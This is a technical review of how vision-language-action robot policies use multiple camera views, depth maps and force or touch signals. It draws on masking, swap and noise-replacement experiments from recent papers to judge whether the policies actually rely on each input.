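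VLAs usually pass every camera image through the same pretrained encoder. In *LEEVLA* (2026), one encoder turns the scene and wrist images into patch vectors, and one projector, a learned map applied to each patch separately, converts these vectors to the backbone's width. The policy then joins the two lists of vectors end to end, so two views of N patches each give 2N tokens, as *ActPrune* (2026) describes. π0.5 turns each image into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 tokens.

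The encoder processes both views with the same weights, so it would produce identical vectors for the same picture whichever camera took it. The backbone therefore needs another way to distinguish the cameras. The simplest is a fixed image order. If the scene image always comes first, tokens 257 to 512 always belong to the next camera. A designer can also put a text label before each image or add a learned vector to all the tokens from one camera.

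None of these tells the policy where the camera is. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) adds this information with Plücker coordinates, which describe the line of sight through each pixel. For a camera at position o and a pixel that looks along direction d, the six numbers are

(d, o × d),

where × is the cross product. They stay constant for a fixed camera. For a wrist camera, software would have to recompute them from the joint angles whenever the arm moved, so they would also tell the policy where its hand is.

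### What is new in a wrist view

The shared encoder applies its web-trained categories to the wrist view too, but objects appear much larger there than in the scene view. If the scene image spans 1.5 m of table and the wrist image spans 20 cm, each scene patch covers about 9 cm and each wrist patch about 1.3 cm. An 8 cm mug could then fit inside one scene patch but would cover about 40 wrist patches. When the hand is very close, the mug may not fit in the wrist image.

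The gripper's fingers also appear in the same place in almost every wrist image, which gives the policy a fixed reference for judging whether an object is between them. Because the wrist camera moves with the arm, an object's position in the image corresponds to an offset from the hand, rather than to a place on the table as it does in a scene view.

Policies can rely too heavily on that offset staying the same. When *WARP-VLA* (2026) changed how the wrist camera was mounted on a real robot, the policies tended to bring the object to its usual place in the image without allowing for the new angle, which left the gripper misaligned. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) found that rotating the wrist camera by 10° reduced π0.5's successes by about 40% but barely affected another VLA, X-VLA.

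Some of the wrist camera's value may come from detail, which another camera could supply. *FoveaVLA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) replaced the wrist camera with high-resolution crops from external cameras. Its policy succeeded on 70.8% of real-robot attempts with one external camera and 77.1% with two, compared with 52.1% for π0.5 with a wrist camera. π0.5 matched it when the target was already in the wrist camera's view, but fell behind when the target was far away or among distractors. The external camera also measured depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the crops.

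### Making things invisible to one camera

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested what policies use from each view. They removed certain things from one camera's image in the simulator, while the other camera still showed them and the physics stayed the same. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-Spatial, training one version of each with state input and one without. Each score below comes from 150 attempts. With everything visible, the policies succeeded 93–99% of the time.

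| Invisible to one camera | π0.5, no state | π0.5, with state | GR00T, no state | GR00T, with state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera: objects | 36.0% | 42.0% | 57.3% | 82.7% |
| Scene camera: whole robot | 13.3% | 50.7% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Scene camera: arm and palm | 18.7% | 63.3% | 44.0% | 74.0% |
| Scene camera: arm and fingers | 75.3% | 89.3% | 81.3% | 92.7% |
| Scene camera: fingers | 96.0% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 96.0% |
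| Wrist camera: objects | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera: whole robot | 6.7% | 49.3% | 4.7% | 73.3% |
| Wrist camera: fingers | 25.3% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 88.0% |

The policies almost always failed when objects were missing from the wrist view, even though the scene camera still showed everything. When objects were missing only from the scene view, the versions without state input still succeeded 36.0–57.3% of the time. LIBERO's layouts are regular, so the policy can probably move roughly to the right place from the instruction alone and then use the wrist view to finish the grasp.

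Removing the objects from the wrist view may hurt the policies partly because it gives them false information. The image shows an empty table, as if there were nothing to grasp, and the policies never saw such a mismatch in training. π0.5 with state succeeded 21.3% of the time when the whole wrist image was blacked out, but 2.7% of the time when only the objects were missing.

Different parts of the robot also matter in each view. In the scene view, the gripper's palm matters most. π0.5 without state succeeded 75.3% of the time when the palm was the only visible part of the robot, but 18.7% when only the fingers were visible. In the wrist view, hiding just the fingers cut its success to 25.3%. This makes sense if the policy uses the scene view to locate the hand and the wrist view to line up the fingers.

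State made up for much of the loss when parts of the robot were invisible. With the fingers missing from the wrist view, state raised GR00T's success rate from 12.7% to 88.0%, presumably because it includes the positions of both fingers. State also made π0.5's movements safer. With the arm and palm missing from the scene view, π0.5 came close to a joint limit in 42.7% of episodes without state and 8.0% with it.

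State doesn't show where objects are, and adding it didn't restore any success when they were missing from the wrist view. It did reduce π0.5's contact with other objects, from 12.6% of steps to 9.5%. The exception was GR00T, which gained 25 points from state when objects were missing from the scene view. Accurate information about the arm's position may have helped it reach the usual spot, where the wrist camera could see the bowl. π0.5 gained only 6 points in the same test. Suh and colleagues trained each version only once, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

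### How the filling affects a masking test

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, painted over parts of the image instead of leaving them undrawn. They applied each mask to every view at once, so their results can't show what each camera contributes, but they do show how much it matters what the masked areas are filled with. The figures are average losses in percentage points across four LIBERO suites.

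| Region | Filling | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | background colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Target object | black | 45.9 | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| Gripper | background colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Gripper | black | 6.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Robot without gripper | background colour | 7.0 | 46.5 | 5.0 |
| Whole robot | background colour | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| Background | black | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |

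On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded 97.4% of the time with a black gripper but 3.2% when the gripper blended into the background. The black gripper's outline was still visible, which was evidently enough for π0.5 in most tasks. A policy can therefore depend heavily on where the gripper is while hardly using its colour or texture.

These results fit those of Suh and colleagues. In both studies, π0.5 without state needed the gripper in view but not the rest of the arm. OpenVLA-OFT, which normally receives state, lost only 3.1 points without a visible gripper, although it differs from π0.5 in many other ways. OpenVLA normally receives a single scene image and no state, which may be why it needs the whole robot in view.

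### Which camera wins when two disagree

Suh and colleagues also shifted the target object by 3 cm in one view and recorded the movement that the policy proposed, without carrying it out. Let u₀ be the movement when both views show the original position, u₁ the movement when both show the shifted one, and u the movement when only one camera shows the shift. Their score is

P = (u − u₀)·(u₁ − u₀) / ‖u₁ − u₀‖².

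P is 0 if the policy ignores the shift in that camera and 1 if it responds as fully as when both cameras show it. The medians below are for the versions with state.

| Distance from hand to target | π0.5, scene | π0.5, wrist | GR00T, scene | GR00T, wrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 6 cm | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 6–12 cm | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| 12–24 cm | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
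| 24–40 cm | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

When the hand is near the object, π0.5 and GR00T both take the object's position almost entirely from the wrist camera. π0.5 relies more on the scene camera when the hand is further away, but GR00T's reliance on it barely increases. The scores cover only moments when the shift had a relatively large effect on the action, so they don't describe the whole task.

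The balance also depends on the stage of the task. When one camera showed an image from 10 frames earlier, π0.5 with state followed the wrist camera in 77% of cases early in the episode, but the scene camera in 61.5% of cases while carrying an object. A held object stays almost still in the wrist view and can block what is behind it, so the scene view may show the destination better. *FlexWAM* (2026) estimates such changes by masking one view at a time and measuring how much worse the predicted action becomes. In one example, the arm blocks the scene camera, the right wrist camera points elsewhere, and only the left wrist camera shows where to put the object.

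Policies without a pretrained vision-language backbone show a similar dependence. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Diffusion Policy with a separate encoder for each camera. Masking the wrist camera lowered success by 56 points on seven LIBERO tasks, and shifting the target by 10 cm only in the wrist view lowered it by 33 points.

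They also trained policies on camera views that were inconsistent with each other. Giving the target a different colour in each view did not detectably lower success. Shifting it by 10 cm in perpendicular directions in the two views lowered success by 3.3 points compared with shifting it the same way in both, with a 90% interval of 0.6 to 6.3. Consistency in position therefore seems to matter more than consistency in appearance, though the effect was small.

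### Policies built without a wrist camera

*Let It Be Simple* removed the wrist camera from its small policy, apparently before training.

| LIBERO suite | Both cameras | No wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.4% | 92.2% |
| Object | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Goal | 96.8% | 88.0% |
| Long | 85.2% | 53.2% |

On the Spatial suite, where π0.5 almost always failed without objects in its wrist view, this policy lost only 4 points. So most of these tasks can be done without the wrist view, but a policy trained with it can come to depend on it.

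The long tasks suffered most, partly because the robot usually has to complete two stages to succeed. Overall success fell from 85.2% to 53.2%. If the stages were equally hard and independent, success per stage would have fallen from about 92% to about 73%. That 19-point drop is still much larger than the drops on the other suites, so the extra stage can't fully explain the result.

Removing the wrist camera also made the policy's choice of action less definite, in that small changes in the starting noise more often produced larger changes in the action. Removing the state did not have this effect, although it lowered success far more.

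Ordinary LIBERO scores probably understate what a wrist camera adds. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) compares a policy that has wrist and scene cameras with one that has only a scene camera. When the test altered the scene camera's viewpoint, the policy with the wrist camera dropped from 98.5% to 79.5%, while the other dropped from 93.2% to 26.0%. The first policy could still use the wrist view, so its 79.5% doesn't show that it had learned to cope with new scene views.

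Adding a third view can also help, but less. In *UniviewVLA* (2026), a side camera raised average success on LIBERO from 93.0% to 95.2%.

### Do feature labels carry over between views?

A bowl may activate different features in the scene and wrist views, even though the encoder is the same, because the scene camera shows a small, complete bowl while the wrist camera may show a curved edge that fills the frame. Alternatively, one feature could respond to bowls in the scene view and to any curved edge in the wrist view. Position labels are even less likely to carry over, because "left of the image" means a place on the table in the scene view and an offset from the hand in the wrist view.

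No study appears to have directly tested what each camera view contributes. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* decodes contact from an average over the text tokens, which can combine information from all the cameras. This can test whether the policy represents contact, but it can't show which camera the information came from. Jiang, Liu and colleagues measured how strongly visual features respond to changes in appearance, but averaged the results across cameras.

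The closest evidence comes from *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, which measured how far changes to the robot and cameras shifted the encoder's output in each view. For X-VLA, the shift in the wrist view predicted the loss of success better than the shift in the scene view (correlations of −0.76 and −0.38). For π0.5 and two other policies, the scene-view shift barely predicted the loss. Yet rotating the scene camera harmed X-VLA more than rotating the wrist camera did. A shift of a given size evidently affects success differently in the two views, but the paper measured shifts in the encoder's whole output, not in labelled features.

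Analysts could check a feature's label by scoring it separately for each camera, because a combined score can hide a failure in one view. Suppose a feature labelled "bowl" fires on 900 scene patches, 873 of them correctly, and on 100 wrist patches, 40 of them correctly. Its overall precision is 0.913, which passes MIND's floor of 0.9, but its precision in the wrist view is only 0.4.

Separate scores for each view are easiest to interpret at the encoder's output. Inside the backbone, attention mixes the views, so a wrist token may carry information from the scene image. An analyst could test for this with the method of Suh and colleagues, by drawing the bowl in both camera images, in each one alone and in neither, and recording when the feature fires. If it fires at a wrist token when only the scene camera shows the bowl, the information must have come through attention.

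Timing also matters in clamping tests. When the hand is within 6 cm of the target, π0.5 barely responds to the target's position in the scene view. Clamping a scene-view position feature at that point might change nothing even if the feature is correctly labelled, while clamping it earlier in the approach could move the arm.

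## What does depth add, and does the policy use it?

A colour image shows which direction an object is in but not how far away it is. For example, a 4 cm cube 40 cm from the camera looks the same size as a 5 cm cube at 50 cm. A depth map distinguishes them because it records a distance at every pixel. In controlled simulations, complete depth maps helped small policies pick up and stack cubes, but the benefit mostly disappeared when the maps had as many missing pixels as a real wrist camera's. The evidence for VLAs is weaker. Much of it comes from retrained models, often using depth that software estimated from the colour image.

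### From a pixel to a point in space

The depth Z at a pixel is usually the distance along the direction the camera faces. If the pixel is in column u, the centre of the image is in column c and the focal length is f pixels, the point's sideways position is

X = (u − c)Z/f.

For a pixel 120 columns from the image centre, with a focal length of 600 pixels and a depth of 0.50 m, the horizontal position X is 120 × 0.50/600 = 0.10 m. The same calculation with the pixel's row offset gives the vertical position Y. Repeating this for every pixel produces a point cloud.

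In this example, a depth error of 1 cm moves the point 1 cm forwards or backwards and 2 mm sideways. A missing reading can cause a larger error, because if software stores it as zero, the formula places the point at the camera. Some policies therefore also receive a validity mask, a second image that marks which depth readings are real.

### Four ways into the policy

The simplest way to add depth is to convert the depth map to a greyscale image and pass it through the ordinary image encoder. This reuses all the pretrained weights, but they were learned from photographs, where a bright patch means a pale surface rather than a near one. The conversion can also lose precision. If 256 grey levels cover 2 m, each level spans about 8 mm.

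A separate encoder for depth maps or point clouds can keep distances in metres, but its features are not initially linked to words. In *Hi3R-VLA* (2026), the action expert attends to point-cloud features alongside image and language features. *From Spatial to Actions* (2025) also sends its spatial tokens to the action side, to avoid disrupting the backbone's language ability.

Another approach, used by SpatialVLA (described below), keeps the pretrained image tokens and adds an encoding of 3D position to each one.

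*MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a policy that predicts depth before it acts. For each training image, an existing depth estimator produces a depth map, and a compression network reduces it to a 10 × 10 grid with one of 128 codes in each cell. The policy learns to generate these 100 codes from the colour image, then up to five points along the hand's planned path, then the action. The backbone has to learn what the codes mean because they are new vocabulary entries, but the robot doesn't need a depth camera.

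### How SpatialVLA adds positions to image tokens

*SpatialVLA* (Qu, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts with the vector x that a pretrained encoder computes for each image patch. A separate network, ZoeDepth, estimates depth from the same colour image. The formula above then gives each patch a position p = (X, Y, Z) relative to the camera, so nobody has to measure where the camera is mounted.

Software next computes sines and cosines of the three coordinates, written γ(p). A small learned network (an MLP) converts these into a vector as wide as x, and the policy adds the two:

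o = x + MLP(γ(p)).

Suppose the patch from the worked example shows a cup at X = 0.10 m and Z = 0.50 m. If the cup moves back to Z = 0.60 m but stays at the same pixel, X becomes 0.12 m and the code changes. The number of tokens stays the same. The MLP starts from random weights, so the policy has to learn from robot data how to use the codes.

Qu and colleagues also trained a version without the position codes and compared the two in simulation.

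| Task | With position codes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can, standard scenes | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| Pick up a can, altered scenes | 81.6% | 68.9% |
| Move one object near another, standard scenes | 85.4% | 62.0% |
| Move one object near another, altered scenes | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 87.5% | 37.5% |

The codes helped in five of the six comparisons, though the last two rows seem to come from only 24 attempts each. The codes may help by giving the policy ZoeDepth's learned knowledge of geometry in a convenient form. They add no new measurement, because ZoeDepth receives the same image as the policy.

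### Does geometry raise success?

In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this more carefully by adding features to GR00T N1.5 from VGGT, a network that reconstructs depth and camera positions from ordinary images.

Small networks trained to predict depth maps of indoor rooms from a model's activations had a typical error of 0.73 m for GR00T's backbone and 0.41 m for VGGT. Feeding VGGT's features into GR00T before its language model reduced GR00T's error to 0.44 m. *SLA* (2026) tried to recover depth maps from the image vectors of a VLA trained on colour images and found no meaningful spatial structure.

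These results don't show that such policies are bad at judging the distances they need, because a policy can represent those distances well without representing the depth of a whole room. MolmoBot's backbone, for example, receives only colour images, yet a probe could estimate the distance between the gripper and a nearby target to within about a centimetre.

Adding VGGT's features before the language model had mixed effects on success. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two policies were equally good.

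| Test | GR00T alone | With VGGT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated kitchens, three cameras | 71.7% | 69.7% | 0.40 |
| Same, after extra training for both | 72.2% | 75.2% | 0.17 |
| Simulated kitchens, one camera | 17.2% | 21.5% | below 0.05 |
| Real humanoid, whole task | 22.2% | 27.8% | 0.51 |
| Real humanoid, reaching the object | 57.8% | 84.4% | below 0.001 |

Yang and colleagues present the result after extra training as a clear gain, but a p-value of 0.17 leaves it uncertain. The one-camera gain is more convincing, and a plausible explanation is that a policy with several views can already work out distance by comparing them. On the real robot, VGGT helped the hand reach the object, but the gain in completed tasks was too small to distinguish from chance. Two other ways of using VGGT made no significant difference to average success in simulation. Like ZoeDepth, VGGT works from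 colour images, so these tests can't show what a depth sensor would add.

Predicting depth tokens seems to help a little at most. *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.1% success on LIBERO with depth prediction and 97.2% without it. Over 2,000 attempts, that is 18 extra successes, which could plausibly be chance. The version with depth prediction is also slower, at about 13 actions per second compared with 56.

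*DepthVLA* (2025) found that its policy did better when it predicted depth than when it received the true depth as input. Learning to predict depth may therefore improve a policy's visual features, whether or not the policy uses the predicted distances to choose its actions.

### Blanking, swapping and corrupting depth

In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) changed the depth input of trained ACT policies, which are small and have no language backbone. They measured the noise and missing pixels of a real wrist camera, then reproduced them in simulation. For each condition, they trained eight policies from different random seeds and tested each one 200 times.

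The table shows three measures, all in percentage points. The benefit is the gain over a policy trained on colour alone. The other two are the drops in success when a trained policy receives a blank depth map or one from another scene. The first three columns are for picking up a cube with different image encoders, and the last is for stacking cubes with ResNet.

| Measure | ResNet | DINOv2 | MoGe-2 | Stacking |
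|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, complete depth | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| Drop with a blank map | 40.4 | 34.9 | 51.8 | 47.6 |
| Drop with another scene's map | 8.1 | 29.8 | 33.2 | 14.5 |
| Benefit, depth with holes | −1.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
| Drop with a blank map | 4.7 | 2.7 | 17.9 | 2.8 |
| Drop with another scene's map | 1.9 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

When the depth map was complete, the policies did use it. But blanking the map exaggerates how much they relied on it, because on the cube-picking task policies given a blank map did 25 to 42 points worse than policies that had never received depth. Blanking makes the map flat, which is unlike anything in training and seems to mislead the policies. Substituting a map from another scene is a better test, because that map looks normal but has the wrong distances.

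A higher score after retraining with depth doesn't prove that the policy uses the distances. In a control experiment on the stacking task, perfect depth raised success by 17.1 points, but a constant value at every pixel raised it by 9.1 points. About half of the gain may therefore have come from the extra network layers.

Noise in the depth maps mattered little. At 20 times the real camera's noise, an error of about 4.5 mm, depth still raised success on the cube-picking task by 5.6 to 11.0 points. Missing pixels did much more harm, and with 16% of the wrist depth map missing, the policies learned to make almost no use of depth.

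The validity mask was largely responsible. When Rasool and colleagues filled each hole with the nearest valid reading but still marked it as missing, depth gave no detectable benefit. Marking the filled pixels as valid restored a benefit of 7.1 to 10.6 points. When they left the holes at zero but marked them as valid, the policies relied on depth again, but without a significant benefit.

Policies trained on complete depth also did badly when holes appeared only at run time. Their success rate was 27.1 points below the colour-only policy's with the MoGe-2 encoder and 14.2 points below it with DINOv2. A robot trained on clean simulated depth and then fitted with a real depth camera could therefore perform worse than one without depth.

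These are strong results for the policies tested, but they cover two simulated tasks, and the missing pixels were mostly in randomly placed squares. Rasool and colleagues expect VLAs to learn to ignore incomplete depth too, but they haven't tested this.

Testing how well a policy tolerates noise can't replace a swap test, because a policy that ignored depth completely would tolerate noisy depth best. In *GAE* (2025), a policy that reads point clouds tolerated noisy depth better than a direct calculation of the arm's movements did, but this doesn't show that the policy relies on depth.

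In *UNITAS* (2026), a policy learns to recover 3D position codes from colour images. The same trained policy succeeded on 84.4% of 10,030 attempts without depth and on 84.7% when it received codes from the true depth. Without any position codes, its success rate was about three points lower than with the recovered codes. Position codes therefore seem to help this policy, but true depth adds almost nothing to what it recovers from colour.

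Predicted depth tokens also need to be tested by replacing them, as *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) did with the written reasoning that a VLA produces before acting. The policy succeeded 89.0% of the time with correct reasoning, 90.0% with gibberish and 91.0% with none. The gibberish changed some gripper commands, so the text affected the policy's actions, but correct reasoning did not raise its success rate. Replacing MolmoAct2's depth codes with codes from another scene would show whether its actions depend on the distances the codes describe.

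### How to label a depth feature

Depth features should be easier to label than most, because an analyst can compare them with measured distances and report the error in millimetres. The label has to specify which distance, because several can change together. As a hand descends towards a cup, the wrist camera's distance to the cup, the gripper's distance to the cup and the hand's height above the table all shrink. The hand's height can also be worked out from the joint readings, so a feature that tracks it may not depend on the depth map at all.

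*VEGA* (2026) argues that visual features deep in the backbone are already entangled with language, so the output of the vision or depth encoder is a better starting point for analysis. In MolmoAct, the compression network can turn a full set of codes back into a depth map, which shows what the policy predicted. However, a single code describes a pattern of depth within one patch and doesn't necessarily correspond to a fixed distance in metres.

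A feature that perfectly matches the measured distance from the camera to a cup could still come from the colour image rather than the depth input. An analyst can test this by making the two inputs disagree while keeping the joint readings the same.

| Distance in colour image | Distance in depth map | Reading if it follows depth | Reading if it follows colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
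| 0.50 m | 0.55 m | 0.55 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.55 m | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.55 m |

A reading of 0.53 m in the second row would mean that the feature followed 60% of the change in depth and so combined the two sources. As with a shifted joint reading, though, the test shows only what happens when the inputs conflict.

The two cubes from the start of this section allow a test of depth use without any conflict. With one camera and a plain background, a 4 cm cube at 40 cm and a 5 cm cube at 50 cm can look almost identical, and only the depth map distinguishes them. If the feature's value is 10 cm higher for the larger cube, the feature must be using depth. If the hand also reaches 10 cm further, the policy is using depth too, though perhaps through a different feature. Clamping the original feature would show whether it affects the reach.

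## What do force and touch signals add, and does the policy use them?

A depth map can show that a plug has reached its socket, but not whether it is sliding in or jammed against the rim. Force and touch sensors can tell the two apart, and they help most when the gripper hides the socket from the cameras. But a policy that receives force readings may make little use of them. Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) rebuilt two published force-aware designs on π0.5 in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, and neither clearly beat π0.5 without force.

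### What the sensors measure

A six-axis wrist sensor gives readings that are easy to interpret, such as 8 newtons along the gripper's axis. The policy turns these readings into a token that, like a continuous-state token, has no ready-made name.

Joint torques are a cheaper source of force information. *TA-VLA* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each joint's torque from its motor current i as τ = kᵢi, where kᵢ is a constant for that motor. A force F on the hand adds J(q)ᵀF to the joint torques, where the matrix J(q) depends on the arm's pose. For example, a 10 N push at right angles to a 0.5 m lever adds 5 newton-metres at the joint, but only 2 with a 0.2 m lever. The motors also have to hold up and accelerate the arm, so it is hard to infer contact from a torque reading until software subtracts those loads.

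Touch sensors on the fingers range from ones that output a single contact bit to small cameras that film a soft pad as it deforms. *Tactile Modality Fusion for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses features from a pretrained touch encoder to scale and shift a VLA's visual features. *FORTH* (2026) describes other designs that align touch tokens with text. An analyst could use that alignment to describe a touch feature in words, which a new projection of six force readings does not allow.

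### How ForceVLA mixes force with vision and language

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ForceVLA*, added force to π0. A learned matrix turns six estimated wrist values into one token, which joins the backbone's output after the backbone has processed the images and instruction. An attention layer mixes all these tokens. A learned router then sends each token x to one of four small networks, called experts, and adds the result back:

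y = x + g(x)E(x),

where E is the chosen expert and g its weight. The last tokens in the sequence, one for each action in the chunk, are projected and added to the action expert's inputs.

The five test tasks were pumping a bottle, inserting a plug, inserting a USB drive, wiping a board and peeling a cucumber. A second set of tests used different objects, a different socket height, a partly hidden scene or an unstable socket.

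| Policy | Five tasks | Altered conditions |
|---|---|---|
| π0 without force | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| π0 with force appended to the state | 40.2% | 32.0% |
| ForceVLA | 60.5% | 63.8% |

Success also depended on where force entered the model. In a separate comparison, π0 succeeded 45% of the time without force, 55% with a force token placed before the backbone, and 60% with force simply appended after it. ForceVLA reached 80% with its expert-mixing module, but placing the same module before the backbone reduced success to 0%. Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to new vectors disrupting what the backbone learned in pretraining.

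These results show that the ForceVLA module as a whole helped, but not how much of the gain came from the force input. The module also adds about 45 million parameters, according to Parés-Morlans and colleagues.

### Why a policy can ignore force

*FACTR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that force stays near zero for most of an episode, so it rarely helps predict the demonstrator's next action. Movements during contact are also tiny, which reduces their weight in the training loss.

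Suppose contact takes up 10% of the steps, and the robot's hand moves 10 mm per step in free space but 1 mm in contact. If the policy's error is a tenth of each movement, the squared error is 1 mm² in free space and 0.01 mm² in contact. Contact then accounts for about 0.1% of the total loss. Even perfect use of the force signal during contact would barely lower the loss, although it might determine whether the robot can insert a plug.

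Joint torques fluctuate even when the arm touches nothing. *Learning When to See and When to Feel* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using them in a small diffusion policy without a language backbone. The robot opened an egg boiler, pulled out a twist-lock connector and sorted bottles by weight.

| Method | Successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Vision only | 15 |
| Torque features appended to visual features | 15 |
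| Learned mixture of a vision network and a torque network | 13 |
| Torque used only during contact | 34 |
| Torque used only during contact, with a learned strength | 41 |

The method in the third row did not put more weight on torque during contact, although it could in principle have learned to. Even when Lei and colleagues gave it contact-gated torque features, its average weight on torque was 0.24 in free motion and 0.23 in contact. ForceVLA routes individual tokens instead of mixing two complete predictions, so its router may behave differently.

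The bottle task gives direct evidence that a policy uses torque. A full and an empty bottle looked identical but belonged on different plates. The vision-only policy placed 8 of 10 empty bottles correctly and none of the 10 full ones. The policy that used torque only during contact placed 7 of 10 empty bottles and 7 of 10 full ones correctly.

### Making vision less useful early in training

FACTR strongly blurs the visual input at first so that the policy has to learn from force, then gradually removes the blur. The main version blurs the vectors that the image encoder produces, though blurring the pixels worked about as well. The policy is a small transformer with no language backbone, and it receives images and joint torques.

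Liu and colleagues tested it on lifting boxes, pivoting objects, picking up fruit and rolling dough. On objects that were not in the training data, average success was 21.3% with vision only, 61.2% with force added and 87.5% with force and the blur schedule. When they knocked down a new box after a successful lift, the policy with force and the blur schedule lifted it again in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 16 of 30 with force but no blur schedule and 4 of 30 with vision only.

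With the blur schedule, the action tokens attended more to force than to vision once the arms touched the box. Without the schedule, attention to force stayed low, but force input still raised success by 40 points, so that policy was clearly using it. The attention plots are therefore weaker evidence than the success rates of whether a policy uses force.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, adapted the idea to VLAs, including π0. Instead of blurring images, they compress the vision and language vectors into coordinates μ + σε, where ε is random noise, and add a penalty to the training loss:

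½ Σ(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes the coordinates pure noise with no information about the scene. Its weight starts high and decays during training. Reported success is higher on five real-robot tasks.

CRAFT also replaces joint angles with joint torques, on the grounds that torque contains at least as much information. The paper's torque formula doesn't support this, because it gives zero torque in every pose when the arm rests at its target without contact. The policy would then have to find the arm's position in the images.

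### Replacing force with noise

Parés-Morlans and colleagues tested whether VLAs use force by training each design twice, once with real wrist readings and once with random noise in their place. Both versions had the same network, so extra parameters could not explain a difference between their scores. Each score comes from 40 attempts on a real robot.

| Design on π0.5 | Plug: force | Plug: noise | Key: force | Key: noise | Button: force | Button: noise |
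|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-VLA | 30.0% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| ForceVLA | 32.5% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| FACT | 57.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% | 17.5% |

ForceVLA used force to insert the key but showed no benefit from it on the other two tasks. TA-VLA showed no significant benefit on any of them. The key task was designed to require force, with keys that looked identical but had different lengths, and a lock that hid the key as it went in.

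FACT, the researchers' own method, uses the current force reading to rescale the activations in every layer of the action expert and takes in the previous two seconds of readings as 30 tokens. During training, readings below 0.5 N don't update the force encoders. Removing the force history cut success on the button task from 75.0% to 12.5%.

The noise test exaggerates how much FACT gained from force, much as a blank depth map exaggerates reliance on depth. A version trained on the same schedule without force input succeeded 37.5% of the time on the key task and 57.5% on the button task. Compared with that version, FACT gained 22.5 and 17.5 percentage points from force, whereas the noise test suggested gains of 55 and 57.5 points.

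Much of FACT's overall gain came from a training change that didn't involve force. Across all five tasks, π0.5 succeeded 39.0% of the time. Training it more on nearly noise-free actions, where it learns small corrections, raised this to 56.0%, and then adding force raised it to 66.0%. Rebuilt versions of ForceVLA and TA-VLA scored 40.5% and 37.5%.

Those low scores don't necessarily contradict the original papers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used motor torques on a different robot, and their full method also learned to predict future torque. It plugged in a charger in 17 of 20 attempts, while π0 without torque never succeeded. They also found that encoding the torque history as one token in the action expert worked better than using many, with 16 successes against 7 on the charger task. They suggest that extra tokens disrupt the pattern the expert learned in pretraining. FACT succeeded with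 30 history tokens, so extra tokens aren't always a problem.

Other VLAs are also designed to use touch at the right moment. *TacVLA* (2026) activates touch tokens only during contact, while *Feeling the Unexpected* (2026) amplifies surprising touch signals. *SimpleTouch* (2026) gives touch its own expert network and trains it to predict future touch. *FAVLA* (2026) predicts how much force is about to change and updates its actions more often near contact. It averaged 88.8% on five real-robot tasks, 19.2 points above the best competing method. FACT's training schedule shows that a force-aware policy's higher score can come partly from something other than force.

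### Is one contact bit enough?

*DexForce* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared full force readings with a single contact bit per finger. The robot hand had six-axis sensors at the base of two fingers, and the bit switched on above 0.55 N. Policies with full readings did better than image-only policies in all six tasks, significantly so in three. In one task, opening an earphone case, policies with full readings succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts, and image-only policies in 1 of 30. Policies with the contact bit did about as well as image-only policies, or worse.

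The action format probably favoured the full readings. To make the fingers press, Chen, Yu and colleagues shifted each recorded position x by an amount proportional to the measured force f:

target = x + 0.0045f,

with distances in metres. A force of 2 N moves the target 9 mm. Since the demonstrated action contains the force, a policy that receives the current force can predict the action more easily. A bit can't supply its size or direction. The advantage might be smaller for policies trained on ordinary position targets.

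In *Contact-Aware Modality Augmentation for Fine-Tuning Robot Foundation Policies*, Park, Kee and Oh (2025) added contact signals to the inputs of GR00T N1.5 on two simulated humanoids. On one, the Unitree G1, the policy received eight fingertip and palm forces. Success rose from 48% without these forces to 94% when they were added to the state input, and to 74% when they had their own token.

On the other robot, the Fourier GR1, the policy received only one bit. Adding it to the state raised success by 2 to 5 points on three tasks. With 100 attempts each, gains that small could be chance. Giving the bit its own token cut success from 46–51% to 10–15%. The robots, tasks and data also differed, so the study can't show that eight forces are better than one bit.

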